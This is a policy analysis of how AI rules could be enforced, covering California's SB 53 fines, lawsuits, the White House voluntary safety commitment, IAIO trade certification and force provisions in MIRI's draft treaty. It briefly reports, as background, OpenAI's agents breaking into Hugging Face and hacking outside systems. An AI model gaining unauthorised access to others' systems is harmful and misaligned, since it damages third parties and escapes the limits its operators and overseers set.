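Customers and investors may punish a company more than the state does. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described how the company could reach a valuation above $2 trillion. A scandal that lowered that value by 0.1% would cost shareholders $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum fine. But a scandal may not deter investors. OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion two months after it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

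The formula also compares the fine only with the company's gain, ignoring the harm to others. If a violation earns a company $600 million and helps someone start a pandemic, a $700 million fine would be large enough under the formula to deter the next company, but it would not undo the deaths. To prevent harm on this scale, a regulator needs the power to stop a release beforehand.

Insolvency weakens even a very large penalty, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $30 million on a safeguard that eliminated the risk. Legislators could require such a company to carry insurance, as American law does for nuclear plants, although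 insurers may struggle to price an accident that has never happened.

Raising the fine may also reduce the chance of detection. Managers have more reason to keep quiet about an incident when the penalty for it is high, and regulators get much of their information from companies' own reports. One solution is to fine concealment far more heavily than the incident itself. SB 53 instead sets the same $1 million maximum for a late incident report and a breach of the company's framework.

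### Lawsuits and personal liability

Only the attorney general can seek the penalty for breaking the safety duties in SB 53, so members of the public who want to sue a developer have to rely on other laws. After the Hugging Face breach, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they rely on California's computer-crime statute and argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

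The argument about autonomy is strong because another California law, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed or used an AI from citing its autonomy as a defence. Liability under the computer-crime statute is harder to establish because the statute covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. The plaintiffs may have to show what OpenAI's staff knew, and the June alert that staff chose not to act on could become important evidence.

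Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. That unpredictability deters developers somewhat, because a jury's award has no cap like the one SB 53 puts on penalties. But it also makes planning difficult for developers, and victims may wait years for compensation.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to use another law. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

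None of the three AI laws fines managers. A manager may therefore collect a bonus for an early release and leave before the company pays any fine. In the United States, a chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. An AI law could similarly make an executive sign each risk report. This would work best against lies, because a court can compare the report with internal emails. It would be unfair to imprison somebody for an honest but mistaken forecast of what a model would do.

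### The White House commitment

The document that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has no legal penalties. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Some lists of signatories name xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

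The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities are almost certainly the same document, since the occasion, the six signatories and the four-part plan all match. Basu and Mascellino use the first name, as do Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, and Duball uses the second.

According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

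- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

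The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

This is a reasonable description of good management, and the third layer goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require an outside audit. But every report stays within the company, which faces no consequences if its board ignores the report. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

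Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and argued that security laws would punish those that neglected it. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

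Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, more modestly described the document as a start. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the risks would fall only with "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers.

The defenders have a point about speed, since six competitors accepted outside audits in one afternoon, while Congress had spent months without passing a bill. But on the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The commitment's first two layers depend on executives listening to such warnings.

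The promise could still gain some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that advertised independent audits but never held them might face a case. Investors could also sue if a company's share prospectus described controls that didn't exist. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and Duball notes that he omitted the FTC.

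### State laws and Washington

Trump opposes new federal rules, and his administration also wants to limit state ones. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Congress has so far been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

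The positions had changed little by the following autumn. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that companies could police themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

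The dispute weakens deterrence even while it is unresolved. If a company thinks there is a 50% chance that Congress or a court will remove a state's law before a case ends, its expected fine in the earlier example falls from $200,000 to $100,000. A federal law could strengthen deterrence by replacing the state fines with larger ones. The worst result for enforcement would be a federal law that removed the states' penalties without adding any.

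National rules would spare companies from having to satisfy several regulators with different forms and deadlines. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act are now similar enough that complying with both shouldn't cost a frontier developer much.

### Regulators and the firms they oversee

A regulator has to understand a violation before it can prove one. The Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also handle research funding and industrial policy. Frontier developers can offer the specialists regulators need several times a public-sector salary. Trump argued for self-policing by telling reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models".

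Enforcement is difficult, but governments regulate other complicated industries. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a panel of scientists can alert it to dangerous ones. Legislators could also charge developers for their own supervision, as the European Central Bank does with the banks it oversees. A 0.1% levy on a company's €50 billion turnover would raise €50 million a year, enough to employ 200 specialists at €250,000 each.

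Fines do little if regulators can't collect them. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, has been fined by several European privacy regulators, but it has no office in the EU and they have struggled to collect. In 2024 the Dutch regulator said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. The AI Act requires a foreign developer of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission somebody to contact but not necessarily any assets to seize.

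Regulators can then try to block the product. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the Chinese company said it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Blocking works because Apple and Google have European businesses to protect, but it can't remove model weights that people have already downloaded.

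Exclusion is a strong threat against a company that earns a lot in the country, but it becomes less credible as the country comes to rely on the company's models. If hospitals, banks and ministries used one developer's system, an order to withdraw it would hurt them immediately, while the benefit to safety would be uncertain. The US government is becoming more reliant on AI. According to Basu, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered entrance to federal services, on the same day the six companies signed their commitment.

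A government that depends on a company can still act against it, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but in that dispute the supplier wanted more limits on its model. A safety regulator would be asking its own government to give up a useful product. The regulator would be more likely to succeed if public bodies had to keep a second supplier ready, so that they could switch within days of a withdrawal order.

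## Consequences for states that break the rules or stay outside

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and most treaties let them leave, whereas a company has to obey the law of the country where it works whether or not it agreed. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

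Governments therefore often have to judge one another, and they are seldom neutral. They may exaggerate weak evidence against a rival or overlook strong evidence against an ally. International bodies also have no direct authority over the companies that train most frontier models. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states but cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its model tests for review. If a company broke an AI treaty, the other members could only accuse the company's government of failing to stop it.

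### One suspected violation, step by step

Suppose a technician tells American officials that a member of MIRI's proposed coalition other than China has installed 10,000 H100-equivalents in an undeclared building. The table shows how the procedure that Scher and colleagues drafted would apply to this case.

| Step | What happens | Time limit | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | American officials compare the report with satellite images and chip sales | None | They may withhold their best evidence to protect a source |
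| Consultation | The accused state acknowledges the concern, then explains | 36 hours, then 5 days from the first notice | It may use the time to hide evidence |
| Inspection | The United States and China approve a visit, and the state opens the site | 24 hours after approval | Either power can refuse, and the accused state can reject individual inspectors |
| Finding | The two powers decide whether the state broke the agreement | None | Either can protect a friend |
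| Response | More monitoring, surrender of chips, a call for sanctions, or force | None | Other members may not take part |

A violation would be fairly easy to establish. Inspectors wouldn't have to prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model, because 10,000 undeclared chips already break the 16-chip cap. Delay is a bigger problem, because inspectors might not enter until the sixth day, by which time the site could have finished a prohibited run.

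During the last 24 hours, officials could watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would stop a convoy of servers, but somebody could still send the finished model abroad over a cable.

If accused, the United States or China could veto both the finding and the inspection. The version of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* uses majority votes, which are fairer in principle but give a superpower less reason to join, because smaller states could outvote it.

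### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would make trade the main penalty. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies or models, an arrangement they call jurisdictional certification. It would work as follows:

1. The IAIO agrees minimum standards with national regulators. For example, a country might have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 chips.
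2. The IAIO checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
5. After a period of notice, a country has to have both trade measures in its own law to keep its certificate.

National regulators would inspect the companies, and the IAIO would assess the regulators. A country with leading laboratories could therefore keep their training methods from foreign officials. But the IAIO would depend on information from the regulator it was assessing. If an American regulator reported that every model had passed its tests, the IAIO might have no independent way to check. Because the scheme covers only civilian AI, a country could also pass every assessment while its army trained the largest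 model of all.

Aviation provides the best evidence that this kind of penalty can work. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against the same standards and can restrict airlines from those that fail. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico had amended its aviation law.

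The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, is another model. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They also note that money laundering itself is hard to measure, so the rise may reflect better laws more than less crime. An AI organisation would also be tempted to count the laws states pass instead of measuring whether those laws work.

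### Whether the scheme enforces itself

Ordinary sanctions face a collective-action problem. Each state that stops trading with a violator loses that trade itself but shares the benefit with everyone, so each would prefer the others to do it. Under the IAIO scheme, a state that kept trading with the violator would lose its own certificate and its access to all other members' markets. Trager and colleagues argue that this partly reverses the problem, because states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcement.

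The argument works if the violator is small. Suppose each of four members does $5 billion of AI trade a year with each of the other three, and an uncertified state does $1 billion a year with each member. Every member would rather give up its $1 billion with the uncertified state than its $15 billion with the other members.

Suppose the uncertified state is a superpower and members decide one after another whether to stay. A member that stays has to cut off the superpower and every member that has already left.

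| Member | Trade with the superpower | Trade kept by staying | Trade lost by staying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion | Leaves |
| B | $12 billion | $10 billion | $17 billion | Leaves |
| C | $8 billion | $5 billion | $18 billion | Leaves |
| D | $4 billion | Nothing | $19 billion | Has no partners left |

At the start only A would have gained by leaving. Its departure made leaving worthwhile for B, and B's departure made it worthwhile for C. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade that ends the scheme or reduces it to a weaker version without compulsory enforcement. The example considers only money, and members that feared unregulated AI might accept some losses. Still, the rule that makes members punish a small violator also makes them leave faster when the violator is large.

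If the United States were uncertified, other countries would have little to withhold. American companies design most of the leading chips and build many of the leading models, so Washington could retaliate in kind. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in chip production, but Taiwan also depends on American weapons for its defence. If China were uncertified, a chip embargo would add little to existing American controls, and a broad import ban would hit the world's largest exporter of goods. The scheme is therefore unlikely to force either superpower to join, though it looks promising for a country like Mexico once both have joined.

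Someone still has to decide to revoke a certificate, so part of the collective-action problem remains. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by the end of 2025 it had not put Russia on either of its lists of high-risk countries, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The IAIO's board would face similar pressure. Trager and colleagues doubt that the IAIO should be a UN agency, because the Security Council's permanent members have diverging interests in AI. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, which would encourage those countries to join but also give them more influence over their own certificates.

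### Imports, ozone and trade law

An import ban on goods that "embody" AI could cover almost anything. If engineers used an uncertified model to help design a car's brakes, a customs officer could not tell by looking at the finished brakes.

Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer faced a similar difficulty. From 1990 they banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they banned exports to non-members. They also restricted products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They then considered banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

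Most goods made with AI are like the circuit boards. A realistic import ban would cover the models themselves and online services that run on them, where a government can at least ask the seller which model it uses. Even this ban would miss open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, partly because of its trade measures. It also helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were available, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere, which would not work for an illegal training run. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

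Trager and colleagues think trade restrictions on uncertified countries would probably be lawful, though they admit that lawyers can dispute whether existing trade agreements cover AI. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow measures that are necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. Separate exceptions cover essential security interests. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO would supply.

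A WTO panel might apply a necessity test, which weighs four things:

- the importance of the public interest that the measure protects
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it
- how much the measure restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

The importance of preventing AI disasters should count heavily in the measure's favour. Trager and colleagues accept that whether it worked, and whether a milder alternative existed, would depend on how states designed it.

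One milder alternative is to test each model. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The WTO's appeals body ruled against the ban in 1998, partly because it excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country's waters. The United States made its rules more flexible, and the appeals body accepted them in 2001.

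An IAIO import ban would face the same objection if it excluded a carefully tested model only because of where its developer trained it. If members let the developer submit the model for direct inspection, the ban would be easier to defend, but the developer would have less reason to press its own government to seek certification.

### Force and withdrawal in MIRI's agreement

An import ban takes months or years to hurt, whereas MIRI wants members to be able to stop a dangerous project within days. Article XII of its draft therefore authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member can act on its own judgement if it has credible evidence that somebody inside or outside the coalition is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement.

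The draft requires these actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Members should normally try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use these actions to seize territory or overthrow a government.

Three details make the limits weaker than they look. First, members may skip the peaceful steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which would always include a site that can finish a prohibited run in three days. Second, the definitions require members to assume that any unauthorised development above the thresholds aims at superintelligence. They would have to assume this even of a laboratory that secretly trained a model slightly above 10²⁴ operations, no better than many models of 2025, and only the requirement of proportionality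 would protect it. Third, the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards but decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently attack a third country's data centre and then veto any criticism.

Members would also promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions. The government under attack would have to decide within hours whether the strike was measured, perhaps while its communications were failing. If the data centre also ran military systems, the strike could look like the start of a wider war. The promise also could not bind a country that never joined. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it lets a state strike first.

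Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force to stop weapons programmes, whether or not a treaty authorises it. They argue that an explicit rule would deter violators more clearly and make the power harder to abuse. They cite as a precedent the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which came after Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors for years. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. A state may obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding a forbidden weapon, and an AI treaty would need to take that into account before anyone launched a strike.

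The case for force depends on how dangerous one violation is. Suppose that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state carries a 5% risk of a war that kills 100 million people, which is an expected loss of five million lives. If the only aim were to minimise expected deaths, the strike would be justified if the data centre had more than about a 0.06% chance of killing all eight billion people. Nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence, so two honest governments could reach opposite decisions about the same data centre.

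A member could leave MIRI's agreement with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses almost the same words but requires only 90 days' notice. MIRI's agreement would also require the state to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips before leaving, and the state could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

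A state that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply with that condition. It could expel the inspectors on the day it gave notice, or give no notice at all. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger safeguards, such as moving the chips to third countries or installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. The switches would make withdrawal much less attractive, but a hacker or a reckless leader could use them to shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the chips.

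### What happened under older treaties

The IAEA can inspect and report, but it leaves punishment to the Security Council and individual states. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) how an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors confirmed violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015, 13 years after the exposure, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief.

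The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying. Iran then gradually exceeded the deal's limits. A state that gives up AI chips or training runs will want assurance that it won't lose its reward because of an election in another country.

The deal also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could restore chip restrictions in the same way, making enforcement the default, as Trager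 and colleagues want.

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and nobody outside the country can account for its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

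According to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), another war began on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear facilities. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that inspectors have still not seen a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argues that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian legislators have also debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Whoever is to blame, the strikes on Iran destroyed machines but left outsiders knowing less about its nuclear material. This trade-off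 would be worse with AI, because bombing a data centre leaves every copy of the model stored elsewhere intact.

In 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American strikes. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan, which made it possible for an international mission to remove about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals within a year. The OPCW's members later found Syria in violation and suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024).

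In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil found that, as of that November, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation of Russia. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at 12 hours' notice, which the accused state cannot refuse. MIRI copied this provision, although no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 27 years. A government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and it also risks facing a demand in return. An AI treaty might do better with frequent routine visits, which don't require anyone to make an accusation.

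**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no standing body of inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not settle the matter until Russia's president admitted the military's role in 1992. Defectors exposed the wider Soviet programme, which the convention's procedures had not uncovered.

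Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect proprietary information. AI companies have the same concern. This history suggests that a treaty without inspectors would give law-abiding states little protection from a secret AI programme, especially since a training run, unlike a leak from a bioweapons facility, would not expose the programme by making people nearby ill.

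Disputes unrelated to a treaty can also end its inspections. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. It had already stopped inspections by then. Russia and the United States still promised to stay within the treaty's limits. An AI treaty between the United States and China could similarly lose its inspectors in a crisis over Taiwan.

### Whether nuclear control is the wrong model

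Some critics think that these comparisons mislead from the start. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, makes three objections to treating AI like nuclear technology:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy.
- A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. AI has no equivalent, because smugglers can move chips and anyone can copy software.
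- Even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

The objection about supply is partly right, because smugglers have moved large numbers of chips and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. But the largest training runs still take tens of thousands of chips from a handful of factories, so controlling supply makes more sense for a treaty that limits only those runs than for one that tries to find every small cluster.

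If AI's value rises gradually, enforcement can be gentler. A state that cheats slightly gains only a little, and the others have time to respond by revoking a certificate or restricting trade. But MIRI expects one superintelligent system to be decisive, in which case a slow response would be useless. The commentary calls superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept. Much of the disagreement over using force comes from these different expectations, and studying how uranium and nerve gas are controlled cannot settle which is right.

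The commentary favors building on standards bodies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, which is also one of the IAIO's models. The commentary's criticism therefore counts more against an "IAEA for AI" and MIRI's agreement than against certification backed by trade.

The comparison with nuclear treaties also sets too high a standard if it leads people to expect an AI treaty to last forever. Wasil argues that compliance with any agreement rises and falls, and that even 10, 30 or 50 years of restraint could give researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely. This is a sensible way to judge a treaty, but it means members should prepare for its end, for instance by agreeing what happens to the chips and stored models.

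### Reasons to join

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so they would join mainly for the benefits. The OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, and the IAEA helps members use nuclear technology peacefully. The Montreal Protocol's fund was important to China and India, which both joined the protocol after the fund was created.

Trager and colleagues propose letting smaller countries ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, which would save each country the cost of building its own technical agency. Aviation has a comparable arrangement. After auditors found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

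Access to computing could be a larger reward. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 10,000 chips would cost roughly $310 million, excluding buildings and power. Running a 70-billion-parameter model at a tenth of the training speed assumed earlier, they could produce about 250 billion tokens a day. That is about 5,000 tokens, or several pages of text, a day for each of 50 million people.

Computing time or access to a hosted model is a safer reward than chips or weights, because the other members can suspend it if a country breaks the rules. Countries that relied on the service would worry about losing it in an unrelated dispute, and Russia's suspension of New START suggests that this worry is reasonable. A treaty could reassure them by allowing suspension only after a formal finding, and by placing data centres in several countries so that no single government controlled them all.

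None of this would attract the United States or China, which have more computing power than any fund could offer them. Each would join mainly to limit the other. Since each would have to accept the same limits, neither would gain much unless its own inspectors had a good chance of catching the other cheating.
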